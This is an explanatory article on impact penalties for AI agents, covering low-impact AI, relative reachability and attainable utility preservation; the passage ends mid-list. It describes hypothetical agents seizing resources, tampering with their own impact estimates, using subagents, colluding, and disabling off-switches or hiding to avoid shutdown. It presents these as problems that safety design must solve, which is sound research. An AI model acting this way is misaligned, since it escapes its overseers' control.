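# Impact measures and low-impact AI as limits on an agent's demands

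## The low-impact agent of Armstrong and Levinstein

An impact measure is a rule for putting a number on how much an artificial agent changes the world. Designers can subtract this number, called the impact penalty, from the score they build the agent to maximise, so that the agent loses points for side effects, which are changes its task does not require. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched the idea in a 2012 blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein developed it in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), a paper they posted online in 2017. The paper is purely theoretical, with formulas and thought experiments but no tests on agents, real or simulated.

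Making paperclips is a simple example of the problem that the low-impact agent addresses. A weak AI told to make paperclips will probably improve the production line. A very powerful AI could make more paperclips with every further ton of steel, every factory and eventually every planet, so the goal as written favours taking all of them. Armstrong and Levinstein add that an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy cancer cells by killing the patient. Asking for less does not obviously help. Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which then uses every resource it can get to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors have not failed.

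These examples reflect instrumental convergence, the general claim that resources, information and survival are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Philosophers dispute how much follows from it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the step from "power would help with most goals" to "most agents will pursue power". The case for an impact penalty holds even if much of this doubt is justified, since it requires only that some capable agents, with some ordinary goals, would score better by taking over more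 of the world.

One remedy is to list the forbidden harms in the goal, but the list has to grow with the AI's abilities. An instruction not to kill anyone soon needs a clause about imprisoning people, then one about making them unhappy. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Low impact*, points out that such a blacklist fails as soon as the AI can affect something nobody thought to include. He and Armstrong hope that "change little" is simpler to specify than "change nothing that people care about".

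### The penalised goal and its baseline

The literature on impact penalties uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it includes where the robot is, where the dirt is and how much charge is left. In each state the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward, and the world moves to a new state. The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, such as 1 for each patch of dirt removed. A discount reduces later rewards. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a patch that the robot will clean two steps from now counts as 0.81. The value of a state is the largest discounted total of reward that the robot can expect to collect from then on, so a state in which the robot has a flat battery in the middle of a dirty floor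 has a low value. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step.

Armstrong and Levinstein mostly do without steps and rewards. Their agent has a utility function, which scores whole outcomes, and it maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here u is the task score, R measures the agent's impact, and μ is the penalty weight, which sets how much impact counts against the task.

The utility function u must have an upper limit, and a modest effort should get the agent close to it. If u simply counted paperclips, a plan that made enough of them could outweigh any penalty. Armstrong's 2012 post uses a score that rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, this score gives the agent at most 1 for any amount of conquest. The penalty R should have no upper limit, because a penalty that stops growing would not deter any damage past that point.

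R measures impact against a baseline state of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To define that world precisely, they send the "on" signal along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it is blocked. The agent then compares its forecasts of the future given X and given ¬X. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box to stop people from seeing whether it is running, so that its mere existence does not count as impact.

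Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the gas blocks the signal, the designers will probably try again. The baseline world then contains nearly the same AI, a little later, so comparing against it constrains the AI very little. They mention possible fixes but don't work them out. Later researchers moved to other baselines for other reasons, as the section on relative reachability explains.

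No agent could comply with a demand to make no physical difference at all. Whether the signal gets through already affects the positions of some particles, and those differences spread and compound for as long as the universe lasts. Measured that finely, every action has an enormous impact. Yudkowsky points out that if all actions carry the same maximal penalty, the penalty no longer affects the agent's choice among them. He adds that this failure could stay hidden in training, while the AI's model of the world is still so crude that most things seem unaffected.

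Chaotic processes create a related difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Changing who becomes president is a large effect, but many other small events could have changed the result, and nobody could have predicted that the breakfast would. So they measure impact by how far the AI's forecast given X differs from its forecast given ¬X.

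### Four ways to measure the difference

Their most concrete measure, which they call twenty billion questions, throws away fine detail on purpose. Pick a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. For any possible world w, let V_w be the list of values that these variables take. Worlds with the same list fall into the same cell and count as equivalent. Then

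$$R = \max_{w} \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

R is the largest difference, across all cells, between the probability that the world ends up in a cell if the AI is on and the probability if it is off. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates them. It matters little that no single variable is important. To keep R small, an AI that is turning the Earth into factories would have to leave billions of unrelated quantities about where they would have been anyway, which should be hard even for a very clever AI. The designers must leave out variables too closely tied to X, such as the AI's own electricity use.

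The formula has two weaknesses. First, R can't exceed 1, because it is a gap between two probabilities, so μ must be large enough to make up for that limit. The second, more serious weakness is that the maximum catches only an AI that concentrates the future in a few cells. Suppose the future is spread evenly over a million cells without the AI, and over a million entirely different cells with it. The largest gap for any one cell is then only one in a million. Adding up the gaps over all cells, as the 2012 post does, gives 2, the highest possible score. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum might work.

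Another measure asks how much it matters to know that the AI was on. Take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, wide enough to include roughly everything people might care about, and a large set ℱ of facts about the world. For each utility function u′ and each selection S of facts, compare the expected score with the AI on and with it off:

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\, S \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S \cup \neg X) \right|$$

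If the AI barely affected the world, learning that it was on should hardly change any of these expectations. This measure is more closely related to human concerns than air pressure in Dhaka is, but it needs a set 𝒰 that covers those concerns. Attainable utility preservation also uses many goals, but it uses them to measure what the agent itself could achieve.

Another approach treats an AI as low-impact if its effects are undetectable. If a person lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they presumably had little impact. The test for an AI is whether an ideal reasoner, looking at the world some fifty years later, could tell if anyone had ever switched it on. With all the evidence, such a reasoner might always succeed, so Armstrong and Levinstein give it a growing random sample of the data and ask what share it needs before the odds between "on" and "off" pass ten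 to one. A world-conquering AI leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to detect it. The printed formula sets R equal to that share, which makes R larger the harder the AI is to detect. To work as a penalty, R has to be reversed, for instance by setting it to one minus the share.

The last option compares only the shape of the two forecasts, such as their averages, spread and number of peaks, and ignores what the worlds contain. An uncontrolled optimiser should narrow the range of likely futures, and this should change the shape. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual tool for comparing probability distributions, fails here because it is infinite whether the AI is harmless or ruinous. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome. The AI is certain to be off given ¬X but has zero probability of being off given X, so the ratio divides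 by zero. Armstrong and Levinstein mention bounded alternatives and leave open whether any would work. They also concede that an AI might produce a forecast with the right shape even though the world it describes is arranged entirely around u.

### Whether the penalty itself calls for power

In the comments under the 2012 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a coarse-grained penalty would backfire. A huge penalty defined over the whole world would give the agent a reason to control the world, so it would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out accidental deviations and keep the world on its baseline path.

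Another commenter replied that the agent can always do nothing, at a penalty of about zero, so if u is limited to between 0 and 1, it will never accept a plan whose expected penalty is above 1. A measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 rules it out. The discussion then turned to chaotic effects. In one comment's example, an AI answers a question with "yes", the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out to destroy Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. The reply was that the penalty compares the AI's beliefs, and an AI that cannot trace the sneeze's effects expects the same chance of a hurricane either way.

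That seems right for an AI of limited foresight, but one that can trace the sneeze may incur a penalty even for doing nothing. The limit on u also restrains the agent only where its actions affect R. None of the four measures mentions resources or power. They penalize changes to the world, so an AI that gathered resources while leaving the measured variables in place would incur no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that an AI that already controlled the world could set the variables to whatever values it liked, so the measure has to detect the AI's impact before it gains that control. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that uses every resource it has, as discreetly as possible, to keep bystanders from noticing its daily work.

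### Setting the penalty weight

Even a perfect R leaves the choice of μ. The natural procedure is to start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Whether this is safe depends on what lies between "nothing" and "too much", and a few invented numbers show how. Suppose the agent has three plans:

- do nothing, with u = 0 and R = 0;
- do a modest amount of work, with u = 0.9 and R = 0.1;
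- seize resources on a large scale, with u = 1 and R = 50.

R is in arbitrary units here. Modest work scores higher than doing nothing when 0.9 − 0.1μ is above zero, so μ must be below 9. It scores higher than seizure when 0.9 − 0.1μ is greater than 1 − 50μ, so μ must be above about 0.002. Any weight between 0.002 and 9 gives the intended behaviour, and this range is so wide that the designers are very unlikely to choose a weight outside it.

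Suppose that people notice the modest work. Other laboratories change their plans, governments respond, and the R of modest work rises from 0.1 to 48. Modest work now beats doing nothing only when μ is below about 0.019, and beats seizure only when μ is above 0.05. No value of μ meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses modest work. As the designers lower μ, the agent does nothing until μ falls below 0.02, then switches straight to seizing resources. The designers would get no warning, because the agent looked safe at every earlier setting.

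Armstrong and Levinstein think this case is realistic. They warn that the agent might still do nothing after a million small reductions in μ, then become dangerous after the next one. They regard being noticed as the central failure of tuning μ, since the mere fact that an AI did something could affect economic policy or later AI development. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that designers may not recognise the edge of the safe range when they reach it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers do not. Attainable utility preservation includes a procedure for adjusting the weight while the agent runs, described in the section on that method.

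### Letting useful work through

The trouble with being noticed is part of a wider problem, which is that the measure penalizes intended effects as well as side effects. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a low-impact AI that builds a house. Living in the house affects a family's careers and the local economy, all of which counts as impact, so the AI might get a better score by building the house and keeping the family out. Armstrong and Levinstein keep R general and make specific exceptions to it, because they think people can describe the good they want from an AI far better than all the harm they fear.

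The simplest exemption from the impact penalty is for the AI's output. Let O be the message the AI sends, and compare the futures given X and O with the futures given ¬X and O. This comparison requires that the same message be possible with the AI off, so a backup system sends random messages in that case. The penalty no longer counts the effects of O's content, but it still counts influence by any other route. Armstrong and Levinstein label the channel unsafe because the penalty gives no protection against the message itself, which could be very dangerous text.

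A narrower exception to the low-impact requirement uses an announcement of success. Suppose the AI is to recommend one stock out of a thousand, and a random picker does the job if the AI is off. A year later, if the chosen stock has beaten all the others, the designers announce that the advice was good. The agent must keep the world where the AI was on (X) and the announcement was made (A) close to the world where the AI was off (¬X) and the same announcement was made. Since a random pick would come out best one time in a thousand, the second world is unusual but not bizarre, and it contains no scheming AI. The AI can therefore give the best advice that chance might have given, and not much else. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump". A is only a condition in this comparison. It would be dangerous as a goal, because an AI told to bring about the announcement could do so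 without making anyone rich.

Their boldest scheme, first set out in Armstrong's post *High impact from low impact* (2015), splits a task between two AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it, but a low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser because saving the planet is an enormous impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice gets credit for giving the correct x-coordinate and must have low impact on the assumption that Bob is off. Bob does the same for the y-coordinate, assuming that Alice is off. If Bob is off, the laser will miss whatever Alice says, so giving the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing and she supplies it. Bob reasons likewise, and the laser hits. If either AI added anything harmful to its output, that would still count as impact under its own assumption, and the AI would be penalized.

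Commenters on the post objected that a clever AI would suspect a trick, or would at least allow some chance that the right y-coordinate arrives from elsewhere. The paper's version partly answers this objection, because Alice may be almost certain that Bob is on, but her goal gives no weight to worlds where he is. The scheme works only while the two stay apart, however. If Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, each must act on an assumption it can see is false, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that the robots' behaviour becomes undefined. In a follow-up, *High impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong concedes a flaw that he calls critical, which is that Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on. (Such helpers, called subagents, are also a problem for the later proposals.) Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on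 Armstrong's 2017 post about the paper, doubted that the scheme was needed. She argued that with a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe system that only does mathematics could find the coordinates, and that without one, an AI might reach the goal "correct x-coordinate" by influencing the world in some unintended way.

### Difficulties that the paper admits

Armstrong and Levinstein end with problems they have not solved. The AI calculates R using its own machinery for estimating probabilities, so an AI that can rewrite itself could change R by altering that machinery. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an agent committed to low impact would take care to keep that commitment in any new version of itself. If R were carelessly defined as "the output of that box over there", the AI could also tamper with the box. Naiff and Goel think the agent has a stronger incentive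 to tamper here than in ordinary cases of meddling with its own reward, because a false estimate of its impact would free it to pursue its real goals in the world.

A more general worry is that the agent's goal may not be stable. A penalty that the agent computes from its own beliefs is not a utility function, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect an agent whose goal is not a utility function to try to change that goal. They leave the question of what it would become for later work.

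The remaining problem is that many AIs might each keep their own impact low while together they transform the world. Yudkowsky describes an especially clear case, which he credits to Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and each would take over all of it if the other stopped. Each can then reason that the job would get done without it, so its own impact is close to nil, however much the two change together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making every AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch, and they distrust patches because people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be well before the idea is safe.

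## Relative reachability, a penalty for closing off options

After Armstrong and Levinstein's purely theoretical work, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, wanted a measure she could test on small examples to check that a penalized agent would behave as she expected. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed penalizing lost options. Their agent loses reward when it becomes less able to reach states of the world that it could otherwise have reached. Smashing a vase, for instance, puts every state with that vase intact out of reach. They changed the paper's baseline in a 2019 revision.

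In both versions, the agent's total reward at each time step is

$$r_t - \beta\, d(s_t; s'_t)$$

Here r_t is the task reward, β is the penalty weight, s_t is the actual state and s′_t is the baseline state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and Krakovna and colleagues argue that earlier work combined them badly.

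The penalty weight, β, has to separate side effects from changes that the task needs. Suppose one robot carries a box across a room where a vase stands on the shortest path, and another makes an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A penalty, by contrast, can be outweighed by a large enough reward. Suppose each breakage incurs a single penalty of 0.5β, going round the vase loses 2 points through delay, and the omelette earns 50 points. With any β between 4 and 100, the box-carrier goes round the vase and the cook breaks the eggs. But β separates the two cases only by how much reward each breakage brings. If the detour lost 60 points, the box-carrier would break the vase at any weight that still allowed the omelette.

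### Three baselines and what they encourage

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. It works well as long as the agent is the only source of change. But suppose a conveyor belt in a restaurant is carrying a dish of sushi towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can't get back to a world that contains the dish, so it is penalized for a loss it did not cause. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The agent has the same incentive to prevent anything irreversible that people do. In a note to her interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna warned that an agent with this incentive may try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop humans from eliminating options.

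The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, which is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's world where nobody switched the AI on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after rescuing it the agent may be penalized at every later step for the difference. It already has its reward, so its best plan can be to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues first called this overcompensation and later offsetting.

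The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The customer still gets the sushi. This baseline came from attainable utility preservation, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in their 2019 revision.

Looking only one step back, however, misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. Just before it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is to use inaction rollouts, in which the agent simulates doing nothing from both states and compares the two futures. The vase shatters only in the future that follows the drop, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets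 go.

An inaction baseline also makes sense only if doing nothing is a sensible default. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would lead to a crash. The agent would then get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. A default policy of following the road would be better, but designers would have to write a new default for each kind of task.

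### Measuring lost options

Reachability describes how easily the agent can get from one state, x, to another, y:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_{\pi}(x;\,y)}\right]$$

R here stands for reachability, not the whole impact penalty as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Because of the maximum, only the agent's best policy for reaching y counts. With γ = 0.9, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.59, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. As γ approaches 1, the number of steps matters less and R approaches the probability of ever reaching y.

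The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Relative reachability covers every state s in the set S of all possible states. For each one, it compares how reachable s is from the baseline with how reachable s is from where the agent actually is, counts any decrease, and averages the results:

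$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\right)$$

The two measures differ in a room with n vases that the agent can break but not repair. This example leaves out discounting and the agent's position, and uses the intact room as the baseline. Each vase is either whole or broken, so the room has 2ⁿ possible states, all of which the agent can reach from the start. Once it has broken k vases, only the other n − k can still vary, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ reachable states. Relative reachability penalizes the share of states lost, 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so breaking one vase scores 0.5, two score 0.75 and three score 0.875. Unreachability is 1 after the first vase and stays at 1, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the rest.

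The relative reachability penalty does grow with the number of vases broken, but each further vase adds only half as much as the one before. The first adds 1/2 and the sixth adds 1/64. If a robot's task requires breaking five vases, needlessly breaking a sixth adds only 1/32 of the penalty it would have added at the start. This shrinking penalty matters for ambitious tasks, which are likely to need many irreversible changes. The 2018 paper suggests giving each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. Weights could correct the problem, but only if somebody supplies the information about which states matter.

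### Tests in small simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues ran their tests in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which means it kept a table estimating how much reward each action would eventually bring in each state, and corrected the table by trial and error. Two of the worlds were the sushi belt and the vase belt. In the third, from an existing DeepMind test suite, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, while a path two moves longer pushes it to the side, where it stays movable.

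In the 2018 version, the agent in the box world earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move. A separate score, which the agent never saw, deducted 10 more points if the box ended up in the corner. On that score, the safe path earns 43 and the short path earns 35. With relative reachability, the agent scored 43 for any β between 0.05 and 2. Two rival penalties did not produce the safe behaviour at any β. One was based on the distance between the positions of objects, and the other on how easily the agent could return to the starting state.

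A penalty based on whether the agent can return to the starting state doesn't distinguish the two pushes. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't put both itself and the box back where they were, so the penalty is at its maximum. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more, because a box in the corner rules out many more future positions.

The 2018 version used the inaction baseline, and its agent also passed the vase test. Without discounting, a rescued vase costs nothing, because the agent could always break it later, so there is nothing to offset. The paper warned that offsetting might return with discounting and long episodes. For the 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues repeated the tests with the stepwise baseline added, averaged over 20 random seeds and chose β for each penalty by a grid search. Offsetting did return. *Designing agent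 incentives to avoid side effects*, Krakovna's summary of the results, reports the following behaviour for the discounted penalties:

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Starting state | takes the sushi | keeps it safe | keeps it movable |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | leaves the sushi | puts it back to break | keeps it movable |
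| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi | keeps it safe | keeps it movable |
| Unreachability | Starting state | leaves the sushi | keeps it safe | pushes it into the corner |
| Unreachability | Inaction | leaves the sushi | puts it back to break | pushes it into the corner |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi | keeps it safe | pushes it into the corner |

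The baseline causes interference and offsetting, but the stuck box comes from the deviation measure, so no choice of baseline fixes it. Under unreachability with the starting-state baseline, the agent passes the sushi test only because the belt has already moved. It can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so taking the sushi would not lower its penalty.

These are good tests of what the formulas reward, but weak evidence about anything larger. Krakovna and colleagues designed the belt worlds to bring out particular faults, and the designs needed some fixing. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version of the vase world, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward each time. She stopped this with what she called a hack, arranging the belt so that the agent could never reach the vase after putting it back.

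### Why the method is hard to scale

To compute relative reachability exactly, the agent needs the reachability between all pairs of states. A room with 20 breakable vases has about a million states and about a trillion pairs. The agent also needs a simulator good enough to predict what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states, but any side effects the sample missed would go unpenalized.

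*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a 2020 paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, gives some idea of how much worse an approximation performs than the exact method. Its premise is that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent gets extra reward for remaining able to do such tasks, but only those that would still have been possible had it done nothing. In a world without chance events, this reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability, and the paper proves that it never encourages interference. The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. In a world with two boxes and two coins to collect, an agent without the extra reward caused two side effects per episode, and one with the exact version caused none. An agent using a neural network to estimate the reward caused 0.53. With three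 boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the agent using the network caused 1.04 side effects out of a possible 3.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly considered side effects when evaluating an agent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) instead judge actions before the agent takes them, citing relative reachability as a precedent. They sort 536 software tools into five classes by whether somebody could undo their effects, and have the agent ask for approval before using the riskier ones. They run into a problem similar to the sushi problem, because restoring a saved copy of a file brings back the starting state but also erases whatever a colleague has added since.

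### The open problem of the baseline

Krakovna soon changed her mind about the stepwise baseline. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted as Vika (2020), she pointed out that it removes the incentive for all offsetting, including the kind people want. For example, an agent on its way to the shop has to open the front door. With rollouts, it is penalized at that moment for the burglars or wind that might come in. Once the door is open, an open door is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. A driving agent has the same problem at a red light. When it accelerates, it is penalized for the predicted collision with a pedestrian, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, driving on is the default, and braking may itself be penalized.

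She proposed going back to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than just once for the rescue, it has no reason to put the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that this works in general. A reward large enough to protect the finished task may also be large enough to outweigh the side effects that come with it, and many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done also has a new reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and needs a new baseline. Krakovna told AXRP that the choice of baseline was still "very much an open question", and added that the inaction baseline becomes less relevant the longer an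 agent runs, because the imagined world without it drifts further from the real one.

Lindner and colleagues also criticise inaction rollouts. A rollout assumes that the agent takes one action and then does nothing, so a robot that jumps is penalised for a fall even if it had planned its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is bad. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of its waste, so it may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes more harmless waste. Krakovna agrees that a useful measure probably can't be neutral about human values. She hopes designers can build those values into the description of the states, which should be as coarse as possible while still distinguishing everything people care about.

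### Gained options cost nothing

Even with better baselines and state descriptions, relative reachability would penalize only decreases in reachability. If a state is easier to reach than it was in the baseline, the difference is negative, the maximum replaces it with zero, and the agent incurs no penalty for that state. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Krakovna co-founded, concedes on its page about the method that people may care about some effects that do not reduce future options. Acquiring resources is often such an effect, because an agent that collects money, keys and machines can usually still reach every state it could reach before, and often sooner.

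Relative reachability also counts only the agent's own options. Without discounting, an agent incurs no penalty for locking everyone else out of a building if it could let them back in. Acquiring resources can even reduce the penalty for other damage. If the agent breaks a vase it can't mend, the original state contributes a loss of 1 to the sum. If it has first acquired a workshop where it can restore that state in five steps, the loss is only 0.41 with γ = 0.9. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses, but under relative reachability an agent that gains power without closing off any of its own options incurs no penalty, however large β is.

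## Attainable utility preservation, a penalty for changing what the agent could achieve

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and his colleagues Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which judges an action by how much it changes what the agent could achieve, whether the change is a loss or a gain. Their example is a robotic factory assistant. If the robot breaks an expensive machine, very little of the factory changes, but the robot can no longer do well at any goal that needs the machine. The hands of the factory clock move all day, but this makes hardly any goal easier or harder.

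Turner and his co-authors assume that designers will sometimes write the wrong reward function, notice the agent misbehaving and correct the function. A robot that went to the wrong room can still follow the corrected goal, but no correction will let it do so if it broke the machine. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal even before anyone has written that goal down. Turner told AXRP that he wanted an agent that could do well by the true human goal while being basically unaware of it.

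### The penalty and its scale

The designers give the agent its task reward R and a set of n auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, which it never pursues. For each one, the agent only estimates its attainable utility, Q_i(s, a). This is the most discounted reward it could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and pursued R_i from then on. The penalty adds up how far these amounts differ from what they would be after a no-op, written ∅:

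$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Doubling every auxiliary reward would double this sum without changing anything in the world. To remove the effect of units, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could achieve after a no-op, and subtract the result from the task reward:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

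The penalty weight here is λ. Suppose the factory robot has three auxiliary goals (a clean floor, widgets and well-kept vases) and could collect 10, 20 and 10 points on them after a no-op, which sum to a scale of 40. Breaking the widget machine would cut the widget score from 20 to 4. That change of 16 is 0.4 after scaling, so with λ = 0.67 the robot would lose 0.27 points. Acquiring a second machine might raise the widget score from 20 to 30, and the robot would then lose 0.17 points even though it breaks nothing.

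The scale also gives λ a natural upper limit. In most of the test worlds, reaching a goal square earns the agent 1 point and ends the episode. The agent can then collect nothing under any auxiliary goal, so every Q_i(s, a) is zero and the penalty equals the scale. The net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 that is 0.33, but at any λ above 1 it is negative, and the agent does better by never finishing. This holds whatever the auxiliary goals are, so designers know where to start lowering λ. In the tests, side effects reappeared only at small values of λ, which left a comfortable range in between. But Armstrong and Levinstein feared the safe range would vanish when people notice the agent's work and react to it, and the test worlds include no such reactions.

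### Why random goals can protect an unknown one

The auxiliary goals in these tests contained no information about what people want, because Turner and colleagues made each one by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. They argue that this works because the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. A broken machine makes most goals that involve the factory harder to achieve, including the correct one, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will usually protect its ability to pursue the correct goal too. If these abilities were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't cause side effects", but five were enough in these tests.

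But the test worlds had only dozens of states, and a rough calculation suggests that a penalty based on random goals shrinks in larger ones. Suppose the agent can stay in the reachable state that scores highest under a random goal, and ignore travel time. The best of n random scores between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). In the room of breakable vases, breaking one vase halves the number of reachable states. With three vases, the number of states falls from 8 to 4 and the average best score from 0.89 to 0.80. With 20 vases, the average best score drops by only about one part in a million.

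Turner and colleagues speculate that when an agent can only partly observe its world, a few auxiliary goals loosely related to its task would be enough, rather than purely random ones. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep those three as auxiliary goals when they give it a more ambitious job. This takes more knowledge than choosing goals at random, but much less than listing every possible side effect.

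AUP also takes less computation than relative reachability, because the agent learns one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal instead of the reachability between every pair of states. The two measures are still closely related. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if each auxiliary goal rewards reaching one particular state, attainable utility generalises reachability under certain conditions.

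### Why gains count, and the off-switch

The penalty also applies when an agent becomes more capable, even though people would not mind if it got better at pursuing the correct goal. Turner and colleagues justify this by considering an agent that is about to be shut down. Once shut down, it can't achieve anything, so its attainable utility is zero for almost every goal. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, then hiding in the factory raises the agent's attainable utilities far above the no-op level. A penalty on decreases alone would ignore this change, and the agent would have a strong reason to hide, because it can't earn its task reward while it is off. A penalty on absolute change strongly discourages hiding. It also discourages the agent from switching itself off unasked, since that would reduce its attainable utilities to zero.

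The comparison with a no-op has to look far enough ahead, however. Suppose that the only auxiliary goal pays 1 point for every step the agent is on, and that the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. With a discount of γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points. Turner and colleagues put the value of disabling the switch at step one at 250 and the value of a no-op at 249, so disabling it incurs a penalty of only 1. The no-op scores so high because attainable utility assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step on, and an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch at step two. (By their own definitions the gap should be 0, since the agent stays on throughout in both cases, which only makes the problem worse.)

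If the agent instead compares disabling the switch with actually being shut down, the penalty is the full 250. This comparison requires inaction rollouts. The agent is still on at the end of the rollout if it disables the switch and then does nothing, but it is off if it does nothing from the start.

### Tests in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. Each world offered the agent one side effect:

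- pushing a crate into a corner;
- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down;
- disabling the off-switch;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back;
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

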